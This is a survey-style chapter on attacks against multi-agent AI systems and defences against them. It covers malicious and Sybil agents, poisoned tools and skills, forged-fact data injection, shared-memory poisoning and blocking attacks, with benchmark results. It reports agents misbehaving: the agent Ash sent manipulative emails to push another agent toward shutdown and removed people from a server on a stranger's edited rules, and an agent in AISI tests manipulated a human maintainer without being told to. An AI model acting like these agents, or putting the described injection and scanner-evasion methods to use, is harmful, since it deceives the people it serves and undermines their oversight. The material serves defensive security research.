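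Limiting one of an attacker's powers may achieve little if the attacker has a substitute for it. Wang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, two of them malicious. The strongest attackers knew the honest agents' answers, the aggregation rule (the procedure that combines several answers into one) and the model that the manager agent ran on, and they succeeded in up to 100% of tasks. Attackers who knew none of this could estimate the honest agents' answers by running similar agents of their own. When the manager summarised the ten responses, these attackers still caused a wrong final answer in 61% of news tasks and produced the specific false answer they wanted in 49%.

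The 100% figure is the highest across many conditions, while the others come from one domain, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the extra knowledge helps the attack. But the attack clearly still did harm when the honest answers were concealed.

### One defence under two threat models

Suppose the company gives each of its four agents a private cryptographic key. Each agent signs its notebook entries with its key, and ordinary software, which cannot be persuaded by text, rejects any entry whose signature does not match. The company wants the coder to calculate with the couriers' actual rates.

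In the first threat model, an attacker has stolen the password to the notebook's storage and wants to make one courier look cheap. The attacker can add and change entries but has no agent's key, and the couriers' pages and all four agents are honest. If the attacker changes a rate, the signature no longer matches and the software rejects the entry. The attacker might put back an old signed entry from a month when the rate was lower, so the signature should cover the date and the task as well. With that addition, the defence holds. (The attacker can still delete entries, which stops the work but does not produce a false total.)

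In the second threat model, the attacker has the same goal but has taken over the web reader. Without the notebook password, the attacker can still have the web reader enter a false rate and sign it with its own key. The software accepts the entry because the signature correctly shows who wrote it, but the signature doesn't show whether the rate is true.

The defence was the same in both cases. Signatures would have been enough in both if the company had only wanted to know who wrote each entry. Calling the notebook "secured by signatures" would therefore mean little without also stating who the attacker is and what the company is trying to protect.

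### Sybil attacks

A signature also does not show how many parties there are. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many (Douceur, 2002, *The Sybil Attack*). The attacker creates new identities, each with a valid key, rather than forging an existing agent's identity.

Suppose the company stops relying on one web reader and invites outside agents to report courier rates, then uses the rate that most of them give. Three honest agents register once each and an attacker registers four times, so one of the four parties holds four of the seven votes. If the company recruits ten more honest agents, the attacker can register another ten times, so adding voters provides no protection when registering again is free.

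This undermines any defence that assumes a limit on the share or number of malicious agents. Wang and colleagues propose one such defence, an aggregation rule that picks the answer closest in meaning to a sufficiently large set of the others. In their experiments, it cut the success rate of every attack to nearly zero, even when the attacker knew the rule. But the rule requires an upper limit on the number of malicious agents in each group. They set the limit at two, and two of the ten agents were malicious. That is a fair test when the company chooses all ten, but it would offer little reassurance in a group that anyone could join under several names.

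Yang and colleagues argue that claims about what fraction of bad agents a system can tolerate are incomplete until the system specifies who may join and how it establishes identity. The same problem arises inside a system whose agents can create other agents, because a single malicious agent could multiply during a task. The defender then has to decide whether to trust the new agents as much as their creator and whether to count each one as a separate voter.

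Douceur argued that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. A company can often act as that authority. It could accept one agent per registered business, or charge a deposit for each identity. Both make an attack more expensive, and both keep out some honest participants. (People are vulnerable too: the invented supporters in the AISI incident were a Sybil attack on a human maintainer.)

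### TAMAS

Researchers have built benchmarks of standard attacks to measure how often malicious agents succeed. *TAMAS* (Threats and Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems) contains 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each domain has a team of four agents. The attacker knows the agents' roles and tools but not the model's internals. The attacker can put text into requests or the environment, alter agents' standing instructions, or add hostile tools.

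Kavathekar and colleagues tested six types of attack, three of which do not require a malicious agent. These are indirect prompt injection, direct prompt injection, which adds a hostile instruction to the user's request, and impersonation, which adds a false claim that someone important made the request. For the other three, they rewrote the standing instructions of one or more agents to make them disruptive, contradictory or collusive. They ran the attacks on ten models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-R1-32B, Mixtral-8x7B, two sizes of Qwen3, and Llama 3.1 8B.

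The following averages over the ten models come from their detailed results for three arrangements of the AutoGen framework.

| Attack | Orchestrator in charge | Agents take fixed turns | Agents hand over to one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Impersonation | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| Byzantine agent | 44% | 47% | 47% |
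| Contradicting agents | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% |

The low result in the last row may understate the danger of collusion. Kavathekar and colleagues report that in several cases one colluding agent completed its malicious task and the other failed, which lowered the score. The agents also followed fixed instructions and did not adjust their plan after a failure. If a compromised agent's own actions can count as a success, the rate partly measures whether that agent obeyed the attacker and is a weaker measure of whether it misled honest agents.

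Newer models have been tested only against altered versions of the *TAMAS* attacks. Xu and colleagues adapted the attack prompts to their own simulated companies, where several agents check each sensitive action, and allowed the attacker two compromised agents. The adapted attacks succeeded in 2.3% of trials with GPT-5.5, 15.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and none with Claude Opus 4.7. Because the tasks and teams changed along with the models, the drop can't be attributed to better models alone.

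Xu and colleagues also tested attacks in which the two agents' false messages supported each other and an automated attacker revised them after each failure. These attacks succeeded in 55.6% of trials with GPT-5.5, 51.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61.8% with Claude Opus 4.7. In one case, two compromised agents vouched for a customer's identity and device. A third agent correctly flagged the activity as risky, but an honest agent reset the customer's password anyway. The attacker had considerable power because it could read the messages between agents, but it did not control the agent that held the dangerous tool. The most capable models that *TAMAS* tested are probably a poor guide to how current models handle crude attacks. The near-zero success rates for crude attacks also understate how vulnerable current models are to careful ones.

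### One hostile agent steering the rest

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (Nöther, Singla and Radanović, 2025) comes closer to measuring induced misbehaviour. In its benchmark, BAD-ACTS, the attacker controls one agent, which keeps up its normal role while trying to make another agent carry out a specified harmful action. The benchmark excludes cases where the hostile agent could perform the action itself. It has 188 harmful actions in four settings: a travel-booking team, a financial newspaper, a small software company and a debate. In the travel setting, the hostile agent might try to get the messaging agent to ask the user for credit card details.

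Nöther and colleagues made each agent hostile in turn and repeated the experiments three times. The overall attack success rates were 44.7% for Llama 3.1 70B, 41.5% for GPT-4.1, 34.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 32.8% for GPT-4o-mini, 28.6% for Command-R, 27.2% for Mistral-Nemo and 24.6% for Qwen3-32B. The last two figures are probably too low, because those models sometimes failed to follow their roles or use the tools. In travel planning, where Qwen3 had no such trouble, the attack succeeded in 64.6% of trials.

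Nöther and colleagues conclude that larger models are often more vulnerable than smaller ones of the same family. Their results are consistent with that, but the hostile agent always ran on the same model as its victims, so victims running on larger models also faced a more capable manipulator. Varying the victims' model while keeping the attacker's fixed would separate these two effects. Their finding that teams with a central or hierarchical structure tended to be safer has a similar problem, because each structure was paired with a different task.

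BAD-ACTS also tests two simple defences on four of the models. A warning in every agent's standing instructions had little reliable effect. In the detailed results, it lowered the attack success rate slightly for two models and raised it for GPT-4.1 and Mistral-Nemo. A guardian agent that read the messages and stopped the run if it saw hostile behaviour worked better. It cut the success rate by 55% for Llama 3.1 70B and 24% for GPT-4.1, with false alarms in about 5% of cases. Attacks on GPT-4.1 still succeeded roughly 31% of the time, even though the hostile agent made no attempt to get past the guardian. There appears to be no published rerun of BAD-ACTS on newer models.

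### The OWASP guide and its critics

Organisations that build multi-agent systems need a checklist of threats. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, offers one in its threat modelling guide for these systems. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) write in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* that it covers many established attacks, including tool misuse, poisoned memory, manipulation of an agent's intent, rogue agents, exploitation of trust between agents, and deception by agents that an attacker has compromised or impersonated.

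They list ten further classes of threat that they consider missing and seven they consider only partly covered. The missing classes include agents that develop covert signals, a planner that overrides a checking agent's objections, and an attacker who splits a forbidden job among agents that each do something permissible. Another is damage caused by the defences themselves, such as a filter that rewrites a message and removes context the recipient needed. The partly covered classes include collusion that emerges without a plan, backdoors that let copies of a model cooperate, and agents that turn against other agents because their objectives conflict.

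Some of these additions stretch the meaning of "threat". Muddled reasoning that passes from a planner to the agent carrying out the plan is a reliability problem, and a guide that tried to cover every way a team can fail would be hard to use. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt illustrate most classes with a short invented scenario, so readers can't tell from the list which gaps matter most. The more persuasive additions are hostility without an attacker and harm from agents that each follow the rules, because people using a checklist that begins with "who is the attacker?" will tend to miss both.

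One of their partly covered classes is AI-driven manipulation of open-source software maintainers. They compare it to the attack on xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, in which a contributor spent years gaining the maintainer's trust before adding a backdoor. Less than a year after their paper, the agent in AISI's tests tried something similar on a real maintainer without any person telling it to.

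## How tools, files and shared memory are corrupted

An attacker who can't get an agent into the team can still alter something the team uses, such as a web page, a tool or a shared notebook. The attacker can then leave, and the change can still affect any agent that comes across it later.

### Three ways to classify a corruption

It helps to ask what the attacker altered, when, and how the change misleads an agent.

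The attacker can alter an artifact's content, description or behaviour. The content is the information it holds, such as the rates in the notebook. The description is the text agents use to select and operate it. The behaviour is what it does when an agent operates it.

An artifact can be corrupted when it is created, when it is updated, or while it is being used through a channel that is meant to be open, such as an inbox that accepts email from strangers. The timing determines which checks can find the corruption. A company that inspects a tool before installing it can't find a change the publisher makes a month later.

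A corrupted artifact can mislead an agent with planted orders or false facts. An agent that follows a planted order abandons its task or adds something to it, while one that believes a false fact continues with its own task but gets it wrong. *SPA* (2026), a paper on protecting agents that keep information between requests, gives the example of a plan that follows exactly the steps the user wanted but sends the money to a bank account the attacker chose.

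| Example in the team of four | Altered part | Time | Misleads by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description of a new rate-lookup tool asks agents to include the address book with each query | Description | Creation | Order |
| A new version of the tool understates one courier's rates | Behaviour | Update | False fact |
| A stranger's email tells agents to forward all invoices | Content | Use | Order |
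| A planted web reader enters an old rate in the notebook | Content | Use | False fact |

One attack can alter several components of a tool server. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (2025) presents 114 malicious tool servers, built as test cases and sorted by the component that carries the attack. It argues that grouping attacks by their visible effects, as earlier studies did, hides attacks that combine components, and that existing defences do worse against these combinations. For example, a harmless-looking instruction and a harmless-looking program can be dangerous together if the instruction tells the agent when to run the program and what input to give it.

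### Forged facts

Developers have made good progress against planted instructions, at least the familiar kinds. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 935 of these attacks on an agent that used GPT-5.2, and only 0.2% succeeded, even without an added defence. When they ran 108 attacks that forged facts instead, 49.1% succeeded against the same agent.

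The forged facts were of a particular kind. When an agent reads an email, the mail tool returns some data that the mail service produced, such as the sender's address, and some that the sender wrote, such as the body. Choi and colleagues call the first part trusted data, $D_T$, and the second untrusted data, $D_U$. The model receives both along with its instructions $I$, and the attacker can add text $D_A$ only to the untrusted part. When a planted order works, the model responds roughly as if the attacker's text had been part of its instructions:

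$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U)).$$

In agent data injection, the model responds as if the text had been part of the trusted data:

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U)).$$

If the body of an email contains text that looks like the beginning of another email, a language model may see two emails, the second apparently from whomever the attacker named. This can happen because only punctuation separates the email's parts. An ordinary program reads that punctuation by exact rules, but a language model judges what the text most resembles, so the imitation doesn't have to be exact.

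Suppose an employee asks the mailer to send the parcel costs to the address in the latest message from accounts. A stranger has already sent an email containing text that looks like a second email, from accounts, with a new address. The mailer follows the employee's request but takes the address from the fake message, so it sends the costs to the stranger.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated three versions of the attack against real products. The first targeted agents that operate a web browser (Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser). A product review contained a fake entry for a button that would show more reviews, but the entry used the identifier of the page's real "Buy Now" button. An agent asked to summarise the reviews tried to load more of them and clicked "Buy Now" instead, which bought the product.

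The other two versions worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In the first, a user asks the agent to apply a fix for a software error, but only if the project's maintainer recommended it. A stranger's comment contains text that looks like a separate comment from the maintainer, so the agent runs the stranger's command. In the second, the description of a proposed code change contains a fake record of the agent checking the code, so the agent concludes that it has already done the check and accepts the change.

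Most of these products ask the user for approval before acting, but that helped little. Claude in Chrome asked for approval without specifying which element it would click. The coding agents explained their reasoning, but they based it on the forged fact, so the action looked reasonable and routine to the user.

Defences against planted orders also did badly. A filter that scans incoming text for signs of an attack caught 326 of the 935 orders and none of the 108 forgeries, which contain no orders. Another defence, which uses a model to check whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, did not flag 94 of the 108 forgeries because the actions did fit.

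Random identifiers worked better. The click attack failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gives each page element an identifier that an outsider can't predict. When Choi and colleagues added random tags to the names of data fields, the attack success rate fell from 49.1% to 28.7%, and the agent completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a false transaction in a history it was adding up.

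Choi and colleagues classify all this as indirect prompt injection, although the narrower meaning of that term excludes it because there is no instruction. An agent can discount an ordinary false price on a web page because it comes from a stranger, but here the attacker forges the information the agent would use to decide whom to trust.

The agent tests used one model from December 2025, and newer models may do better. In separate tests without an agent, all six models were vulnerable, with success rates of 31% to 43% on structured records and 33% to 100% on web-page data. The attacker has to know the format in which the agent receives data. The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the technique in a real attack. Woohyuk Choi, one of the researchers, told the publication that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the problem but had not told his team of any fix.

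### Tools and skills

A tool's description can affect an agent before the tool runs, because the description is in the prompt from the start. Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, divide the Model Context Protocol (MCP) ecosystem into hosts (the applications that agents run in), servers (which provide the tools) and registries (which list the servers). Servers describe their tools to the agent in structured text, and thousands of the servers come from community contributors.

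A dishonest publisher can use a tool's description to praise the tool so that the agent picks it over an honest rival, to ask for information the tool doesn't need, or to give orders about other tools. If the company installs a currency converter whose description contains an order about email, the mailer may follow that order even if it never uses the converter. An engineer who reviews only the converter's code will find nothing wrong. *SPA* therefore treats tool descriptions as a separate route of attack from tool outputs.

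A skill is a folder of written instructions, scripts and other files that an agent loads when it needs a new ability. The agent is supposed to follow its instructions. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents treat a loaded skill as trusted and run its scripts with their own permissions.

In early 2026, the security firm Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the open-source assistant OpenClaw. It judged 341 of them malicious, and 335 of those appeared to come from a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as tools such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers and video summarisers. Their documentation looked professional and listed a program that users had to install first, which was malware that stole passwords and other data.

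The attackers corrupted the descriptions at creation by including an instruction that looked like a normal setup step. A few other skills on the marketplace had corrupted behaviour instead. Two of them did search a prediction market, but each search also gave an attacker access to the machine.

It is less clear whether people or agents carried out the ClawHavoc instructions. Koi mostly describes a person downloading the program or pasting in a command, while Ji and colleagues describe the agent fetching and running it. Only the second case involves an agent being made to misbehave, since in the first the attackers deceived a human. Koi counted skills, not victims, so we can't tell from its figures how often either happened.

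By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. This was more than double its earlier count, but the share had fallen from 12% to under 8%. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17% in the marketplace's first weeks. Straiker estimates that about 5% were malicious or in a dangerous grey area. These firms all sell security products, and they examined different samples under different definitions, but malicious skills were not rare by any of their estimates.

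A larger survey by another vendor, OX Security, covered 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22% of the MCP servers that the firm flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or corrupted tool descriptions, and 16% ran code on installation or loading. Among flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or corrupted descriptions, 0% ran code on installation or loading, and 44% contained instructions to send data out, which the firm evidently did not always count as prompt injection. These are the vendor's own counts, and they cover only flagged components, so they don't show what share of all components is malicious. They suggest that a company that looks only for hostile code will miss many hostile skills.

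Marketplaces may not catch malicious MCP servers. OX Security says that in one investigation, 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without any review.

### Documents

A document can change after an agent has decided to trust it. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave several OpenClaw agents email accounts, memory files and a shared chat server, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to mislead them. One agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5.

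A researcher who was not Ash's owner suggested that the two of them write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash agreed and saved a link to it in its memory file. The document stayed on an outside website where the researcher could keep editing it, so whenever Ash opened the link, it got the researcher's latest version, which could differ from the rules it had accepted.

The researcher added "holidays" on which agents were to behave in certain ways. On one, Ash sent manipulative emails to another agent to try to make it shut down. The researcher also added a table of banned members with their alleged offences, and Ash removed those people from the server when asked to enforce it. The table combined an order with false claims, since it relied on Ash both accepting the rules and believing the accusations. Ash also shared the link with other agents without being asked, which is how this kind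 of corruption can spread.

Ash refused about half the time. When it did, the researcher reworded the document, sometimes using what Ash had said in its refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. This tells us little about how often other agents would comply, because the experiment involved one agent, a persistent attacker who reminded Ash to read the rules, and a setup that went against OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent. Shapira and colleagues only wanted to show that such failures are possible.

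Ash could have avoided part of the problem simply by saving the text it agreed to instead of a link. The later edits would then have had no effect until Ash or its owner approved them. But Ash would still have let a stranger help write its rules.

Most documents that agents read are ordinary web pages with no such special status. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that a site's owner or contributors can plant instructions in its pages, as can someone who breaks into the site.

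In *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Searching for familiar phrases mostly turned up articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Google's Gemini model judge the purpose of each match and then checked the results by hand.

Most of what remained was crude. Some site owners had left pranks for AI assistants, such as an order to change their tone. Others wanted assistants to add context to a summary, promote their business, or go away. A few pages were designed to extract data from an agent, and several contained commands to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so this could be a large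 increase or a handful of extra pages.

The finding of low sophistication depends partly on the search method. The search looked for familiar phrases, which a careful attacker is less likely to use, and the archive leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. The search also couldn't find false facts, such as a false courier rate, because they involve no suspicious wording.

In the same month, the security firm Forcepoint described ten planted orders it had found on public pages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One contained a payment link, a fixed sum of $5,000 and full directions for the transfer. Neither Google nor Forcepoint reports that an agent obeyed any of the orders they found.

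### Shared memory

Some teams of agents keep records of tasks they solved and consult them when a similar task comes up. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (November 2026), Ahn and Chang tested an attack on these records that they call MIMPA. A malicious agent helps the team get one task right so that its false note about a later task is stored with the success.

Three agents answered multiple-choice questions. Each gave an answer, read the others' answers and revised its own, and the majority answer became the group's. One of the three was malicious. It could act only through its ordinary contributions to the discussion, because it could not write to the memory, change stored records or alter the other agents' messages.

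The attacker knew a future question and had a wrong answer it wanted the team to give. In up to three of the ten questions before that one, it answered normally and added a note supporting the wrong answer. The attacker claimed the note applied only to the later question, so it didn't disturb the current one. The team answered correctly, and the system saved the whole discussion as a success. When the later question arrived, the system retrieved the three most similar records and showed them to every agent as the team's past successes.

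For the attack to succeed, the system has to store the note, then retrieve it, and the note then has to change the team's answer:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of reasoning questions, this was $0.988 \times 0.866 \times 0.380 = 0.325$. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, storage and retrieval almost always worked, and the note changed the answer about 80% of the time.

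Ahn and Chang also tested the attack with parts removed. The table gives success rates for GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, as a share of the questions the team answered correctly without an attacker.

| Condition | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker makes the false claim directly, with no stored note | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| The note is in memory and an honest agent has replaced the attacker | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
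| The note is in memory and the attacker points to it | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| As above, but an auditing agent reviews the discussions afterwards | 15.7% | 45.8% | 67.2% |

Agents found the same claim much more persuasive in a record of a past success than as one agent's opinion. In a medical example, an honest agent recognised that the drug to avoid was a problem in heart disease, but still gave the wrong answer because it followed the stored note. Even after the attacker was gone, its note misled the team far more often than the attacker did by arguing directly, so removing the attacker isn't enough if its notes remain.

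In the last row, an attack counts as stopped if the auditor flags any of the discussions involved. The auditor helped least with medical questions, probably because it could not easily tell from the discussion that a specialised claim was false. The agents could work out the answers to reasoning questions themselves, so they could more easily notice and resist a false note.

A more selective memory also weakened the attack. With G-Memory, an existing system that organises past experience before reusing it, the full attack succeeded in 22.2%, 34.2% and 39.5% of cases on the three benchmarks. The system retrieved a poisoned record only a little over half the time. The note was also less effective without the attacker. On TruthfulQA, the note alone misled the team in 13.9% of cases, compared with 25.3% when the attacker argued directly without a note.

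Ahn and Chang ran each condition only once, and parts of their setup favoured the attacker. The attacker knew the order of the questions in advance, and a small model set to low reasoning effort may be easier to mislead than a frontier one, although Gemma 4 31B, a larger open-weight model, showed the same pattern. The defender had an advantage too, because the basic memory stored a discussion only when the team's answer matched an answer key, which a real team wouldn't have. The note was still stored because this check covered only the answer and not the rest of what the agents had said.

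### Signatures and pinned versions

When a publisher signs a tool, its software calculates a code from the tool's files and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. Malware can be signed in the same way, and the ClawHavoc publishers could have signed every one of their skills. A valid signature therefore shows who published a tool but not that it is safe.

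A signature still helps if the publisher has a reputation to lose, or if a marketplace can ban dishonest publishers and keep them out. But if registration is free, a banned publisher can return under another name. It often isn't clear who the publisher is. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX Security could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, the main library of JavaScript code.

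Pinning blocks updates to a tool until a company has reviewed them. The company records a fingerprint of the files in the version it reviewed, and its software refuses any other version. Straiker recommends signing and pinning tool servers and turning off automatic updates. The company then has to review each update itself, and it goes without any security fixes in the update until it does.

OX Security's survey suggests that pinning would often not have helped. It reports that 82%, presumably of the components it had flagged, were malicious in the first version it observed, so there was no clean version to pin or return to. It also reports that 67% ran on the publisher's own computers. A company can pin the description that such a server sends, but it cannot check whether the code behind the description has changed.

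Signing and pinning also do not protect the files that a skill links to. The skills in ClawHavoc sent people to downloads hosted elsewhere, which an attacker could replace without changing the skill itself. The link in Ash's memory file had the same weakness.

None of this would stop the forgeries that Choi and colleagues tested. The tools were legitimate and unaltered and would have passed every signature check. The attacker only supplied text for the tools to fetch.

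### Scanning before installation

Scanners examine a skill's files before anyone installs it. Some look for known patterns, others use a language model to judge the skill, and some do both. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested several scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills.

| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 937 of 4,000 |
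| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 of 4,000 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 of 4,000 |

Scanners that look for explicit signs of malware rarely raise false alarms, but they can miss malicious skills because the harmful step is often a plausible setup instruction in plain language. Scanners that use a language model can recognise such a step, but they also flag harmless skills that need to install programs or ask for passwords.

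Snyk's result may be a little unfair. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a later comparison of scanners, excluded Snyk Agent Scan because the tool focuses on prompt injection and security weaknesses rather than malicious skills as such.

The false alarms matter more on a real marketplace than in a benchmark where half of the skills are malicious. If Sentry's scanner had the same error rates on ClawHub in mid-February, when Koi counted 824 malicious skills among about 10,700, it would catch about 811 of the malicious skills and also flag about 2,300 harmless ones. Roughly three out of four warnings would be false, and a reviewer who sees that many false warnings may well start to ignore them.

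Attackers can also adapt to scanners. Ji and colleagues disguised 1,613 real malicious skills without changing what the skills did, and over 90% got past each of the eight scanners tested.

### Running a skill in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a skill can run without reaching anything valuable. An agent uses the skill there while monitoring software records what happens. SandyClaw, a commercial product described in *Trust Me, Import This* (2026), logs the agent's actions, network requests, changes to files and attempts to read the machine's settings. This is meant to catch attacks even when a skill's text is disguised, because a skill that steals a password still has to read the password and send it somewhere.

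Ji and colleagues built a sandbox tool called SkillDetonate that marks sensitive data and follows it through files, programs, network traffic and the agent's own text. It detected 97% of the attacks in a benchmark of 150 malicious skills and falsely flagged about 2% of harmless ones. On malicious skills collected from real marketplaces, it detected 87%. The best pattern-based scanner detected 99% of those skills when they were undisguised but only 10% when they were disguised, while SkillDetonate's rate stayed about the same. A company would do best to use both, since the scanner detected more of the undisguised skills.

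If the 2% rate held for ClawHub, SkillDetonate would raise about 200 false alarms there instead of 2,300. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners built to stop* reports that SkillDetonate takes about two and a half minutes per skill, which is slow for a scan but acceptable if each skill is scanned only once.

The main weakness is that the sandbox only records what the agent does during the test. If the agent skips the harmful instruction, there is nothing to detect, and this was the most common reason SkillDetonate missed real malicious skills. Testing before installation also can't catch changes that a server's publisher makes to the code later.

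False facts are even harder for a sandbox to detect. A rate-lookup tool can understate one courier's prices without reading any passwords or contacting an unexpected computer. To discover the problem, someone would have to compare the tool's answers with the couriers' real rates.

### Labelling memory by source

Software could label every entry in the company's notebook with its author, its original source and the task it came from. If the web reader copies a rate from a courier's page, the label should name the page as well as the web reader, because the rate on the page may be false even if the web reader copied it accurately.

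Labels have to survive when agents combine information. If an agent produces a result $y$ from inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the careful rule is that the result inherits every source:

$$L(y) = L(x_1) \cup \dots \cup L(x_n).$$

The coder's three totals would then carry the labels of the couriers' pages and the project folder. The company could set a rule that the mailer may include a value from an outside page in a message but never use one as the recipient's address.

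If the labels are just words in the text that the model reads, an attacker can imitate them, much as the attacks by Choi and colleagues imitated the names of senders. So ordinary software should keep the labels outside that text and enforce the rules itself.

Choi and colleagues tested a system of this kind, called CaMeL. In its strict form it stopped all 108 forgeries, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5% without a defence. Much useful work requires acting on what outsiders have written, and strict rules often block this. A less strict form let 23.1% of the attacks through. Choi and colleagues traced this to a programming error that dropped the labels when a model extracted a value from a longer text. Labels in the notebook could be lost in the same way whenever an agent summarises an entry.

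Labels might also weaken the attack on shared memory, since the false claim persuaded few honest agents when one teammate made it openly. Ahn and Chang recommend checking each contribution and its source before storing it, but they did not test this. Even if a label correctly identified the attacker, the other agents would see the name of a teammate whose answers had been right until then.

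## How misbehaviour spreads from one agent to the next

A false note in shared memory can mislead agents that never interacted with its author, as Ahn and Chang's attack showed. How far the harm spreads depends on what the misled agents do next. If the coder only gets one total wrong, the damage may end there. But if it also passes on the content that misled it, it has become an infected agent, and the next agent may pass that content on too.

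### Copied text, restated beliefs and blocked agents

People use "spread" for at least three things. Agents may pass on a hostile text word for word. They may accept a false claim and restate it in their own words. An agent may also get stuck giving a useless reply that makes its recipients get stuck too. Each can happen through direct messages, or through the notebook after the source has gone.

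| What spreads | Through direct messages | Through the notebook, after the source has gone |
|---|---|---|
| A copied text | A courier's page contains an order to repeat its text in every report. The web reader repeats it to the orchestrator, which repeats it to the coder. | The web reader saved the text as an entry. The courier takes the page down, but a week later the mailer reads the entry and copies it into an email. |
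| A restated belief | The web reader reports a false rumour that a courier is closing. The orchestrator tells the coder to leave that courier out. | The coder noted "use the other two couriers". A month later, the orchestrator plans a new task around that advice. |
| A blocked agent | The web reader sends the orchestrator a useless message that asks for the same message in return. The orchestrator starts repeating it and stops giving out work. | The company restarts the web reader, but the message is still in the notebook. The coder reads it and gets stuck. |

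A restated belief is much harder for a company to find in its files than copied text, because the wording can change completely. The coder's advice about the other two couriers, for example, shares no words with the rumour. Restated beliefs can also spread without an attacker, as the mistaken belief about the scorer did in the Hugging Face incident.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, studied blocking. If $P$ is the prompt an agent receives and $R$ is its reply, their attack aims for

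$$R \Leftrightarrow P,$$

meaning that the reply works as the same prompt again. The agent sends it to itself, which keeps it blocked, and to its neighbours, which blocks them. This looks like imitation, but the agents aren't copying behaviour they have observed. Each one follows an instruction it received, so blocking is really a copied text whose effect is to stop work. The instruction also looks harmless, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests may not help.

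In groups of ten agents that shared their chat history, the attack blocked between 30% and 92% of the agents, depending on the model and the software. Zhou and colleagues compared it with a plain injected order to repeat an action and get others to repeat it. Their attack usually did better, but not always. With five GPT-3.5 Turbo agents on the AutoGen framework, it blocked 22%, compared with 74% for the plain order. (They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash in these groups, all of them old models now.)

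### The infection model

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of infectious disease to predict how fast a hostile image would spread among agents that chat in pairs. Each agent keeps an album of recent images. When it starts a chat, it picks an image from the album and sends it with a question, and the other agent saves the image in its own album.

In every round, the $N$ agents split at random into $N/2$ questioners and $N/2$ answerers. Let $c$ be the share of agents that carry the hostile image. A carrier that asks a question passes the image to a clean answerer with probability $\beta$. Each carrier loses the image with probability $\gamma$ per round, for example because newer images push it out of the album.

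A given chat pairs a carrying questioner with a clean answerer with probability $c(1-c)$. The $N/2$ chats therefore produce about $\beta c(1-c)N/2$ new carriers, while $\gamma cN$ carriers recover. Dividing by $N$ gives the rate of change:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c.$$

The share stops changing when the right side is zero, which happens at $c = 0$ and at

$$c^* = 1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\beta}.$$

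The second value is positive only if $\beta > 2\gamma$. At or below that threshold the image dies out, however many agents carry it at the start. The factor of two appears because a carrier can infect others only when it asks the question, which it does in half the rounds.

If $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the steady share is $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$, so three quarters of the agents end up carrying the image. While carriers are still rare, each one infects about 0.4 others per round and stays a carrier for ten rounds on average, so it infects about four others in total. A defence could stop the spread by cutting $\beta$ to 0.2 or raising $\gamma$ to 0.4.

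A larger population delays the spread relatively little, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of $N$. With the same values and one initial carrier, the image reaches half the agents after about 24 rounds in a population of a thousand and about 47 rounds in a population of a million.

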